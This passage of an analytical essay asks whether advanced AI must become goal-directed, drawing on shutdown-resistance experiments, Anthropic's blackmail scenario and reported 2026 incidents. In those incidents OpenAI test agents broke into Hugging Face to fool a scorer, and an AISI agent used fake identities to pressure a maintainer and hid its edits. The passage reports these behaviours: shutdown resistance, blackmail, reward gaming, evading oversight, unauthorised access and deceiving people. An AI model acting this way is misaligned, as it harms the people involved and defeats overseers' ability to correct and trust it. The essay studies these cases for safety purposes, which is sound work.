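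The same improvement can lengthen a model's time horizon, as measured by METR, and make its failures less consistent. Suppose a model always fails a ten-hour task, so its error-incoherence on that task is 0. If a later model completes the task in half of its attempts, its error-incoherence is 50 per cent, even though it is better at staying on target by any ordinary standard. This addresses a question from one reader of the Hot Mess critique, who asked how anyone could think that AIs become less coherent as they improve when the whole industry is competing to raise METR's numbers.

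#### Lasting goals or better work?

METR's results fit Soares's prediction that AIs would show more "wanting", at least in the weak sense of persistence, as they became able to do longer tasks. When a model completes a task that would take a person 12 hours, it has kept to one target through many steps, which GPT-4 could rarely do.

Longer time horizons don't show how much better models have become at getting past obstacles, because making fewer mistakes also lengthens them. An agent that never repaired anything could raise its horizon from one hour to 12 by cutting its chance of ruining the task from 50 to about 6 per cent an hour. Real models do find and fix some of their own mistakes, but METR's figure only counts finished tasks. Researchers could measure recovery separately by breaking something halfway through a task, such as a file the model depends on, and checking whether the model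 finds another way to finish.

Longer horizons are even weaker evidence of goals that last beyond the task. In these tests, the instructions set the target, and the score depends only on whether the model reaches it. A model whose only goal was to complete the current request could have the same horizon as one that kept a goal of its own from task to task. To distinguish them, someone would have to cancel a long task partway through, give the model different work, and see whether it tried to return to the original task.

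## AI systems that resisted shutdown or exceeded their tasks

Bostrom's list of convergent goals suggests that an AI with almost any long task will have reason to avoid being switched off and to gather resources. Since 2025 researchers have seen AI models do both, first in staged tests and then, in July 2026, against real companies and people. The dispute is mostly about why the models behaved this way.

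One explanation for such behavior is that the model tries to complete its assigned task by any means it can find, and has no use for survival or resources once the task is over. Another is that the behavior is a habit learned in training. If working around a broken tool was often rewarded, a model may do it again without considering whether it helps. A third is that the model has a lasting goal of its own, such as staying in existence, that it pursues in every task.

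Task pursuit is enough for premise four, but the scenario in which an AI feigns good behaviour requires a lasting goal, so it matters which explanation is right.

### Shutdown during a maths test

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism so that they could finish a set of maths problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes a later version by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. Schlatter's team gave thirteen models a series of problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next one. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

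Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the instructions added that the model should shut down even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time. Its rate fell to 2 per cent when the instructions gave shutdown priority over literally everything else.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that the models were confused about what their users wanted. Its researchers built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through each version 1,000 times:

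| What the model was told | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the message arrived | 7% |
| A shutdown message may arrive, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but shutdown comes after the maths is finished | 100% |

The 7 per cent looks worse than it is, because the researchers counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure to comply, even an attempt to save answers first. Gemini sometimes treated doing nothing as the way to accept the shutdown, so the clearer instructions also told it to keep requesting problems.

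Gemini's written reasoning supports the researchers' explanation. In every run where it failed to comply after an advance warning, its reasoning included the need to finish the maths or at least keep its progress. In 89 per cent of these runs, the reasoning also included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini complied in all of their 500 runs too.

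A perfect score over 1,000 runs doesn't prove that a model will always comply. A model with a true failure rate of 0.3 per cent would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure. Google DeepMind accepts that resistance might reappear with more runs or a different test. Its researchers also didn't test Grok 4, which had been the hardest model to get to comply.

One reader replied that ambiguous instructions and instrumental convergence are compatible explanations. In the reader's view, the model tried to prevent the shutdown because it would have stopped the model from finishing the maths, and a clear instruction can outweigh that reason without removing it. The reader also pointed out that nobody can list every harmful action that might help with a task, so developers can't rely on forbidding them one at a time.

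One of the researchers answered by distinguishing two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model avoids shutdown because shutdown would interrupt its current task. In the general kind, training has given it a tendency to preserve itself whatever the task. He thought the narrow kind explained everything the researchers had seen. The critic saw no deep difference, since a model that reasons this way about maths only has to infer that staying on helps with other tasks too.

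The critic seems right that the narrow kind is instrumental convergence. But being able to repeat the reasoning for every task doesn't give the model a lasting goal, because the reason to resist shutdown ends with each task. The best evidence for this is in the last row of the table. Once Gemini had submitted its answers, it let the operators shut it down every time, as task pursuit predicts. A strong wish to survive would have given it a reason to resist even then, though Gemini may not have believed the threat was real.

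Thorstad adds that the maths test involved no serious harm, and that resistance despite clear instructions came mostly from one of the thirteen models. These are good reasons not to infer much about catastrophes. They are less reassuring about ordinary use, where people often give conflicting instructions without noticing.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic tested a higher-stakes scenario when it released Claude 4 in 2025. As Thorstad describes it, Claude could infer from a set of fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

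Anthropic then tested models from several developers and published the results as *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Models from every major developer in the tests sometimes took harmful actions when they had enough autonomy and faced obstacles to their goals. These included blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could have led to someone's death. Anthropic attributed this behavior to deliberate reasoning rather than confusion, but said it knew of no such case outside tests. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces parts of *Agentic Misalignment*.

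The scenario itself may explain some of the blackmail. A model that finds a deadline in one email and a damaging secret in another may take the whole thing for a story or a puzzle, in which blackmail is the fairly obvious next move. The results show that models can find and use blackmail as a means to an end, but they are weak evidence of how often a model would do so in a real office.

These results also don't show whether a model's goal was lasting or temporary, because the threat was always immediate. Anthropic noted that an AI could conceivably act against people who weren't yet a threat. If a model whose task ended on Friday worked to discredit someone who might shut it down next year, its task would be a poor explanation for that behavior.

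### The break-in at Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings.

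OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and use security flaws. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and was told that any other approach would fail. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, but meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

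ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks can't be done in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the correct answers. But they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject any answer they hadn't found through the specified flaw, so they spent days trying to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find out how the scoring worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

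METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 as having a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. METR didn't have time to check the classifications closely.

The agents' interest in infrastructure and credentials looks like a convergent instrumental goal, since both would help with almost any plan for cheating. The agents often had no clear idea how the break-in would help them and just hoped to find something useful. They also worked together to get better internet access and build shared tools, even though different agents had different programs to break into.

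#### Risking their own runs

Self-preservation was much less evident. An agent has less reason to avoid shutdown if others can carry on its work. Many agents volunteered for experiments that could crash their own run or make them fail their task, because the results would help others. One agent with much of its budget left hesitated over such an experiment and then wrote, "Sacrifice rational." Another, whose budget was running low, handed its notes to a newer agent with the same task.

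Some of these agents had little to lose, since they believed the scorer would fail them anyway. But an agent's pursuit of its own task can't easily explain why it would give up a real chance of finishing that task to help other agents with theirs. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to work together in certain settings, so helping other agents may have been a trained habit. The agents may also have treated messages from other agents as instructions.

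#### Knowing that it was wrong

Ambiguity explains much of what happened in the maths test, but it explains the break-in much less well, because agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server", which excluded Hugging Face. Another noted the same problem but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

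Such doubts rarely stopped the agents. At least one refused to join the attack. Another considered emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and asked the group for permission. A third agent vetoed the email as social engineering, although the group was already using systems it had broken into. If shaped cognition depends on training to rule out bad options, the training ruled out some here but missed much worse ones. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them tried.

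The agents worked hard to hide their cheating from the scorer, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide it from people. This evidence fits an attempt to pass the test better than it fits a secret plan against OpenAI. However, METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse the transcripts, and couldn't rule out that the model had misled its researchers.

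#### What training had rewarded

OpenAI's technical report calls the agents' actions an unintended "byproduct" of trying to solve the evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the actions were misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. Both descriptions can be right, because the agents pursued a passing score rather than the task in their instructions. This fits Christiano's view that successful systems may come to pursue reward or something correlated with it.

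There is also some direct evidence of habits learned in training. In May 2026, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet but couldn't open the files it needed, so it tried to get unauthorised internet access. Four days later, another agent left a note asking others to upload a missing file. According to OpenAI, the internal model that led the July attack had trained during a period when agents could use this sort of unintended message board.

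Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, during one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when the proper tools were missing or broken. Some received reward afterwards, which could have strengthened the behavior. An impossible task in July would then have been familiar to the agents.

Reece (2026), in *OpenAI has published a technical report on the Hugging Face hack*, quotes OpenAI's finding that agents rarely "gave up", even when a task appeared impossible, and that some took greater risks as they reasoned for longer. Reece suspects that working together almost convinced the agents that they could do what none could do alone.

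The break-in had elements of both the industrial accidents that Hägele and colleagues predicted and the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. It began with broken tasks and a mistaken belief about the scoring, but hundreds of agents then spent days working towards the same unwanted result. Their agreement is weaker evidence of a shared goal than it seems, because they were reading one another's messages. They were also a small minority of the agents that OpenAI had started.

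### Fake identities in a British test

On 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its systems during another security test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models, in which agents had to solve a challenge such as finding a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and turned off the developers' safeguards against misuse.

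Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, spread over ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). Most of the 19 actions came from a single agent's sustained effort, so they aren't 19 separate decisions to break the rules.

In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure a volunteer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The volunteer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

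AISI concludes that the agent did all this to solve the challenge. No one had told it to deceive people or specifically told it not to. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt also led agents to believe they couldn't succeed within the rules. This can't be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

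The agents at OpenAI mostly tried to deceive an automated scorer, while the agent at AISI deceived people whose approval it needed. The agents' pursuit of their tasks explains this difference well, since they used deception wherever it would help them complete the task. AISI is still unsure when its agent realized it was dealing with real people and to what extent it thought the scenario was fictional.

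### Telling the explanations apart

One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack called it a "major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A reader suggested that the system might simply have been trying very hard to complete its task, and that hiding information or influencing the evaluator helped it do that. This explains much of what happened in all four cases, but trained habits probably matter too, especially at OpenAI. None of the four cases requires a lasting goal to explain it, and the fact that some agents sacrificed their own runs is evidence against a strong wish to survive.

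Researchers could test whether agents probe systems and break rules to complete their tasks or out of habit by changing whether this behavior helps. They could repeat the ExploitGym runs and tell the agents truthfully that nobody will check how they found their answers. Agents acting only to pass would then submit the answers and stop, while agents with a habit of probing systems might continue. Researchers could also give agents easy tasks and working tools, so that they had no need to break the rules. The AISI runs in which agents broke the rules unnecessarily suggest that habit may play some part, though an agent can also break rules because it overlooked an easier route.

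A model's training history could provide stronger evidence. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. If a model started probing its surroundings only after a run that rewarded probing, and stopped after developers removed the reward, habit would be the natural explanation. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

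To find a lasting goal, researchers would have to look for something a model pursues across unrelated tasks, even when it makes the model worse at them. For example, a model might secretly copy itself while translating a novel, while booking a flight, and after its user had cancelled both jobs, even though copying helped with neither. Researchers would also have to check that training hadn't simply rewarded copying. A model that copied itself out of habit could look much like one that did so to survive, until researchers made copying useless for survival and checked whether the model still did it.

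A model that knew researchers were testing it might hide a lasting goal by complying every time. Gemini often suspected that the shutdown message was part of a test, so its perfect scores are less reassuring than if it had believed the threat. Researchers would learn more from cases where a model has no reason to suspect a test and could actually keep itself running after its work is done.

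## Many narrow services or tools instead of one agent

The systems that broke into Hugging Face or dodged a shutdown were all agents, meaning that someone had given each one a task and the means to carry it out. Some critics doubt that transformative AI requires such systems. They think many AIs could do the work together, each with a small job that has a definite end and no goal beyond it. A program that translates text or checks building plans has no use for money or survival, however good it gets.

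Someone who makes this objection can accept premise two, that reliably achieving a hard result takes steering. They deny only that an AI has to do the steering.

### Dividing up the work

Drexler (2019) gives the most detailed version of this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence*, and calls it Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. He starts from what people want AI for, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient, and calls each of these a service. Different services need different skills, and none needs all of them.

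Each service also has a bounded task. Drexler's favourite example is translation, where a system takes in a text, produces another text, and is finished. It might know a great deal of chemistry and psychology, which could improve its translations, but it would still have nothing to do after the last sentence. Drexler expects that training it harder for quality and efficiency would narrow its focus further, because spending computation on anything else, including gathering resources or protecting itself, would make it worse at its job.

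He supports this with the orthogonality thesis, which people usually cite as a reason to worry. If almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, a very intelligent system can have a goal as narrow as translating one contract.

He then separates learning from doing. An expert who could no longer form long-term memories might still solve today's problem brilliantly. Software companies similarly collect data from thousands of self-driving cars, train a new version centrally, test it and send it to the whole fleet, so the version on the road doesn't have to improve itself.

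Finally, Drexler applies the same idea to AI development. One service might search for better network designs while others build tests, design chips or find out what customers want. People do these tasks now, so if AI can gradually take over human tasks, it can take over these too. Better services then help build better services, and progress could become very fast. In CAIS a whole industry improves without any individual system needing to work on itself, whereas earlier writers had imagined a single machine rewriting itself until it far surpassed its makers. Eventually the services cover everything people want to automate, including creating new services on request. Drexler argues that a self-improving general agent would then have nothing valuable to add.

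Drexler thinks the case that all these services together amount to a single utility maximiser is extremely weak. A group of rational agents need not maximise anything as a group. One service can propose a bridge design while another looks for faults in it, and the customer benefits because they don't share a goal. He adds that a service that acts only once can satisfy the coherence axioms trivially, since it has no second choice that could conflict with the first.

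Drexler acknowledges that CAIS has risks. He sees no clear boundary between services and agents, and he warns that services might interact and produce unintended agent-like behaviour. People could also use the services to build a dangerous agent, and he thinks someone will probably build a general agent unless others actively prevent it.

He found it implausible that training a single system would be the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving, and that view has held up poorly. Developers have since built general models that translate, write software and answer medical questions, so a hundred services may now be one model with a hundred sets of instructions. Much of his design still applies, because each copy can do a bounded job and start without any memory of the others.

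Checks between services become less reliable when the services are copies of one model. Suppose each of two critics misses 10 per cent of the dangerous flaws in a design. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1 per cent. If they are copies and miss the same flaws, the figure stays at 10 per cent.

### An AI that only answers questions

In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed another way to avoid agents, which they called Scientist AI. It would have two parts. One would form theories that explain the available data, and the other would use the theories to answer questions. Since several theories may fit the data, each answer is a probability that takes all of them into account:

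P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(T | data) × P(answer | question, T)

Here T is a theory, and the sum runs over all theories under consideration. Suppose a chemist asks whether a new compound will damage the liver. The AI assigns 70 per cent probability to a theory on which the risk is 10 per cent, and 30 per cent to one on which it is 60 per cent. Its answer is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 25 per cent.

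The calculation doesn't consider what anyone will do with the answer. This matters because a forecast can affect what it predicts, as when a warning that a bank will fail leads people to withdraw their savings. An AI rewarded whenever its forecasts came true might learn to make self-fulfilling ones. Scientist AI is supposed to avoid this because it is trained to estimate the probability that follows from its theories and data.

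Bengio and colleagues hoped that such a system could speed up research and act as a guardrail for AI agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action would cause harm, and other software would block the action if the probability was too high.

The design is harder to fit to a whole research programme. A scientist has to choose experiments, which Yudkowsky considers a kind of planning. Scientist AI could identify which of ten experiments would probably reduce its uncertainty most, and it would still only be answering a question. But if a laboratory connects it to robots that always run the experiment it identifies and send back the result, the combined system acts, even though the AI's calculations haven't changed.

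### Why tools might become agents

In the early 2010s, Holden Karnofsky suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one to a driver, who decides whether to take it. He called this a tool. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the result. The pseudonymous writer Gwern published the best-known reply to this family of ideas in 2016, before CAIS. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will beat tools in two ways.

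The commercial argument is about speed. If a person has to approve what an AI proposes, the person eventually becomes the slowest step. Let h be the share of the total time that the person takes, and suppose everything else becomes k times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h) / k).

If a person accounts for half the time a process takes, improving the AI can never make the process more than twice as fast. In high-frequency trading, where firms compete over tiny fractions of a second, that limit would put a firm at a severe disadvantage.

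People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", a human and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the humans mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, according to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, teams increasingly won because the opposing humans made mistakes, sometimes by clicking on the wrong thing.

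The other argument is that agents will be more intelligent as well as faster, because they can choose what to learn from and what to compute. A program that has seen 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat will learn more if it can request more photos of cats. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, but it became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that humans had never reached. There is also a short proof that an agent can do at least as well as a tool, since it can always choose to only answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when acting doesn't help.

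The commercial argument seems stronger than the one about intelligence. Asking for more photos of cats is an action, but a program can do it without having any goals beyond its training. Drexler could also have a development service choose the training data and still release a translator that chooses nothing. The short proof leaves out the harm that mistakes can do. An agent with permission to delete a company's records is as good as a tool without that permission only if the agent never deletes them by accident.

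*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds that developers can't make an AI a docile tool just by wanting to, because training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven. Its examples include OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix some broken tests. This shows that models trained on hard problems can take unexpected initiative, but it is weaker evidence about an AI that only translates, because no one has trained that AI to get around obstacles.

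### What companies are building

Companies have moved towards agents, much as Gwern predicted. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues report in *Institutional AI* (2026) that developers increasingly deploy language models as systems that plan, use other software and act with limited human intervention. AI companies are trying to build agents partly because their users want them, according to *Aren’t AIs just tools?*.

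Some of these agents still have narrow jobs, though. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes agents ranging from programs that automate one specific workflow to general personal assistants. Developers usually give a model instructions and software that suit it to a particular field, and this can make it worse at other work.

The demand for agents counts against the idea that customers will be content with tools that only give advice. It is less of a problem for CAIS, which includes agents as long as their tasks are bounded. An agent that spends six hours fixing a website and then stops is roughly the kind of product Drexler described. It is still unclear what happens when a company links many such jobs together to get one large result.

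### A drug from a hundred services

Suppose a company uses a hundred AI services to develop a drug for a kidney disease. One proposes proteins for the drug to act on, another designs molecules, another predicts side effects, and others plan the trials and analyse the results. Each service answers a request and then stops.

At first, a project leader makes every hand-off between services. When a trial shows that the molecule damages the liver, the service that analyses trials reports this and stops. The service that designed the molecule does nothing, because nobody has sent it a new request. The project leader reads the report, decides that the protein is still a good target, and asks for molecules that the liver will handle differently. She steers the programme through these hand-offs, so if she had resigned that morning and nobody had replaced her, it would have ended, even with a hundred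 excellent services available.

Now suppose the company adds a planning service and lets it make the hand-offs. The planner reads a file containing the goal and everything that has happened so far, and writes down which service to use next and what to ask it. Other software carries this out and adds the result to the file:

next request = Plan(goal, record so far)

Each call to the planner is a bounded task, like a translation. The planner reads a file, writes a few lines and stops, and it remembers nothing afterwards. Yet when the liver results arrive, the next request will be for a different molecule. If the firm that supplies the side-effect predictions goes bankrupt, the next request will go to a competitor. An observer could predict the programme better by assuming its goal is an approved kidney drug than by studying any of its parts.

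The loop is what makes the system steer toward its goal. The goal stays in the file, the results come back, and the software acts on what the planner writes. If any one of these were missing, the programme would stop responding to problems. The hundred services are no more goal-directed than before, but the system as a whole is now a consequentialist in the behavioural sense.

Premise four applies to this system in a slightly unusual way, because self-preservation would attach to the programme instead of to any particular AI. The planner has no reason to protect itself, since another copy could read the same file and continue. But a good planner will request a backup of the file, a second supplier for the laboratory, and a larger budget if its forecasts cover them, because the programme does better with them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted somewhat similarly when they risked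 their own runs for the sake of the group.

How far the planner would go depends largely on whether developers reward it for each sensible request or only when a drug wins approval years later. Rewarding only approval might also reward ways of getting round cautious regulators. Drexler also suggests that an adviser can learn to find actions that would have good results *if* the client took them, without learning to manipulate the client into taking them.

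#### Whether the company would hand over

Even an honest planner might recommend giving itself more control. *Tools want to become agents* points out that when someone asks a tool how best to use the available resources, the tool itself is one of those resources.

For example, suppose the hundred services run one after another and take a day each, and the project leader spends two days on each of the 99 hand-offs. The work takes 298 days, 198 of them spent on hand-offs. If the services become ten times faster, the work still takes 208 days. If she then lets the planner make every hand-off instantly, it takes 10 days. A planner with no self-interested goals could correctly report that she was the main cause of delay.

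But she could also keep the ten most important hand-offs and let the planner make the other 89, in which case the work takes 30 days. Drexler similarly expects people to delegate tactical decisions, where speed matters, but to have much less reason to give up strategic ones. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and less need for speed, and people can evaluate the advice they get.

These figures also leave out the time taken by patient trials. If the trials take six years regardless, removing her from all the hand-offs shortens the whole programme by only about 8 per cent. The pressure Gwern describes is therefore much weaker in medicine than in share trading or software, at least until someone finds a way to shorten trials.

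Keeping ten decisions for the project leader only helps if she really makes them. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* compares people who supervise capable software to drivers who follow their GPS and gradually lose the skill to correct it. If she approves all of the planner's suggestions because she can no longer tell good ones from bad, the planner is in effect making the decisions. This could happen even if the software never changed and the company never decided to hand over control.

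### When the group acts as an agent

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind take the possibility of steering by a group seriously. They argue that artificial general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent by itself. They expect this partly because the best general model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses will use cheaper specialists and pay for ways to coordinate them.

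In their small example, several agents produce a financial report. One finds company filings, another extracts the figures, and a third writes code to analyse the trends. An orchestrator assigns the work and combines the results, so the group can do what no member could do alone. Like the drug planner, the orchestrator is an obvious place to look for steering. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a better orchestrator could suddenly make an existing network much more capable without changing its agents.

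They also think such a network might emerge without a central orchestrator, if agents can find one another and buy the skills they lack. They argue that these groups, like corporations, may have goals that differ from those of their members. A CAIS system could therefore still act as a consequentialist as a whole, even if every service in it passes its own safety tests. Drexler allowed for this when he called for more study of emergent agent-like behaviour, but Tomašev and colleagues treat it as a central risk.

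They also point out that a network might hire human experts for narrow jobs, such as examining a patient, while it sets the objectives itself. Such a system would have many humans in the loop without any of them directing it. In the drug programme, a hundred nurses who take blood samples give the company less control than one project leader who can change the goal.

Pierucci and colleagues build on this work and describe how agents that behave well individually can misbehave as a group. They cite research on markets in which language-model agents divided products among themselves or competed less, without being told to. Each agent was pursuing the goal it had been given, so testing agents one at a time would miss the problem.

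Collusion alone doesn't show that a group of agents has a shared goal. Prices might stay high just because each agent has learned not to undercut the others. A researcher could test this by making one agent cut its prices. If the others got it to raise its prices again, and found new ways to do so when the researcher blocked the old ones, it would make sense to treat high prices as the group's goal.

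Dividing the work still has advantages for safety. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a group of agents may be easier to govern than one general AI, because people can monitor and regulate the exchanges between the agents. The drug company could log every request, limit what the planner spends, and halt the programme automatically if it starts hiring laboratories at an unusual rate. Pierucci and colleagues similarly propose a formal map of who may act, what monitors can see and which actions carry penalties. However, Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents with thorough safety checks may be slower and more expensive, and so lose business to agents without them. They also doubt that people could check everything once there are very many transactions.

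### A possible design, but not yet a likely path

The objection shows that a system can do very difficult work without any of its AI parts having a broad goal, and that AI could contribute to a transformation while people direct the work, as the project leader does. This counts against the claim that *any* AI able to transform the world must itself behave as a coherent consequentialist, at least on Karnofsky's rougher definition of transformative AI, which only requires that AI bring about a large enough transition.

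His stricter conditions are harder to meet with narrow services. If AI systems have to develop a new technology *unaided*, the project leader can't take part, so a planner, an orchestrator or the network as a whole must decide what to do about the liver results. Premise two would then still hold, but for the whole system that is steering the project rather than for each AI in it.

Drexler gives less reason to think that the world will take this path and keep people in charge of the important decisions. His argument that general agents would offer nothing valuable looks weaker now that AI companies are building agents to meet demand. But some of these agents still do only one bounded job, and companies may have little reason to remove people from the important decisions in fields where people cause little of the delay. The pressure to remove them will be greatest in work that runs entirely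 on computers, such as AI research, where a person's approval is almost the only thing left to wait for.

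## Economic and social change that nobody steers

In the example of the drug company with a hundred AI services, someone wants a drug. Some of the largest changes in history happened without anyone aiming for them. Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. James Watt wanted an engine that burned less coal, and mill owners wanted cheaper thread. They all overcame obstacles to reach their own goals, but none of them was trying to bring about the industrial revolution.

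Transformative AI, as Karnofsky roughly defines it, only has to have effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. It could have them the way the steam engine did, by being useful to many people for different purposes, without steering towards the transition itself. Premise two, that reliably reaching a hard result takes steering, doesn't rule this out, because nobody was trying to reach the industrial revolution. Similarly, a landslide can flatten hundreds of trees without anyone aiming it, even though it takes some skill to hit one particular tree with a boulder.

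### Two narrower claims

The claim that *any* AI able to transform the world will behave as a coherent consequentialist is therefore too strong. Defenders can narrow it to single systems that bring about such a change by themselves. The arguments about long tasks apply in full to an AI that is told to end malaria and then left alone for ten years, because it will have to deal with whatever goes wrong. They don't apply to an AI that reads X-rays in ten thousand hospitals, even if such systems turn out to account for most of the change.

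Defenders can also narrow the claim to AI that can decide how the future goes even when people and other AIs want something else. This is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind when he looked for an act large enough to stop anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. An AI that does this steers almost by definition. But nuclear weapons can decide a war without pursuing anything, because a government chooses when to use them. The narrowed claim is therefore plausible only if the AI makes the important choices itself.

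Both versions leave open whether anyone will build such a system, and how much will already have changed by then.

### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that people should think about AI as they think about electricity or the internet. They count even technologies that transform the world as "normal". They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, and they expect its effects to unfold over decades.

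Their argument depends on how a technology gets from the laboratory into ordinary life. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, lists four steps: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms start using the products, and organisations, laws and customs change to make good use of them. A better model speeds up the first step, but the last can take as long as before.

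The last step can be slow, as it was when factories switched to electricity, an example Narayanan uses in a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little, because they had laid out the whole building around the shafts and belts that carried power from the engine. Most of the gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

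In a September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks. They add that AI can't remove such barriers to adoption by improving its own design, because they are outside the AI. They find this encouraging because, if benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it, individuals, companies and governments have many chances to influence the result.

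Use of an AI capability can lag well behind its release. Nearly a year after the first "thinking" models came out, hardly any ChatGPT users were using them, according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Use of these models rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing a suitable model automatically, which suggests that a product redesign can quickly remove some barriers to adoption.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. Existing firms are also the slowest to change. A new factory could install electric motors from the start, and a new company can organise itself around AI without persuading anyone to give up an old routine. If such companies win customers from older ones, an industry could change much faster than any of its individual firms.

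### Automation across the whole economy

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect much faster change, but they also think it will come from many places at once. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) sets out their case against the common view that AI will transform the economy mainly by speeding up research and development (R&D).

Output per hour of work in the United States grew by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022. Erdil and Barnett estimate that private and public R&D together accounted for about 0.4 percentage points of this, or roughly a fifth. About half came from giving workers more equipment and buildings, and much of the rest came from things like better management and learning on the job.

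They estimate that the US economy spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on R&D labour, and that 1 per cent more labour raises output by about 0.6 per cent. If AI could do most jobs, companies could in effect add workers by buying computers, then use the extra output to buy more computers. They think growth might eventually become ten times faster than it is today, or more.

Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI will automate research first. They reviewed 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job and judged that only six need abstract reasoning alone. The most important task on the list is handling toxic materials safely. By the time AI can do all 14, they argue, it will already have taken over many more routine jobs, so most people will have noticed the change long before AI transforms science.

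Erdil and Barnett argue that even AI research, much of which happens on computers, probably depends on experiments as well as ideas. If so, automated researchers would soon run short of computing power and have to wait for more chips. Erdil and Barnett admit that the evidence for this is weak.

If Epoch AI is right about where the value lies, AI could transform the economy without any particular AI being responsible for much of the change. But even if broad automation produced most of the growth, a small amount of research could determine who, or what, ended up in control. An activity's share of economic value is a poor guide to its effect on who holds power. The Manhattan Project, for example, cost well under 1 per cent of American economic output during the war, and it changed the balance of power between states.

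### Getting what people can measure

Gradual change is reassuring only if people can still alter its course later. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes in two parts how they might lose that ability. The first could happen without an AI that seeks power.

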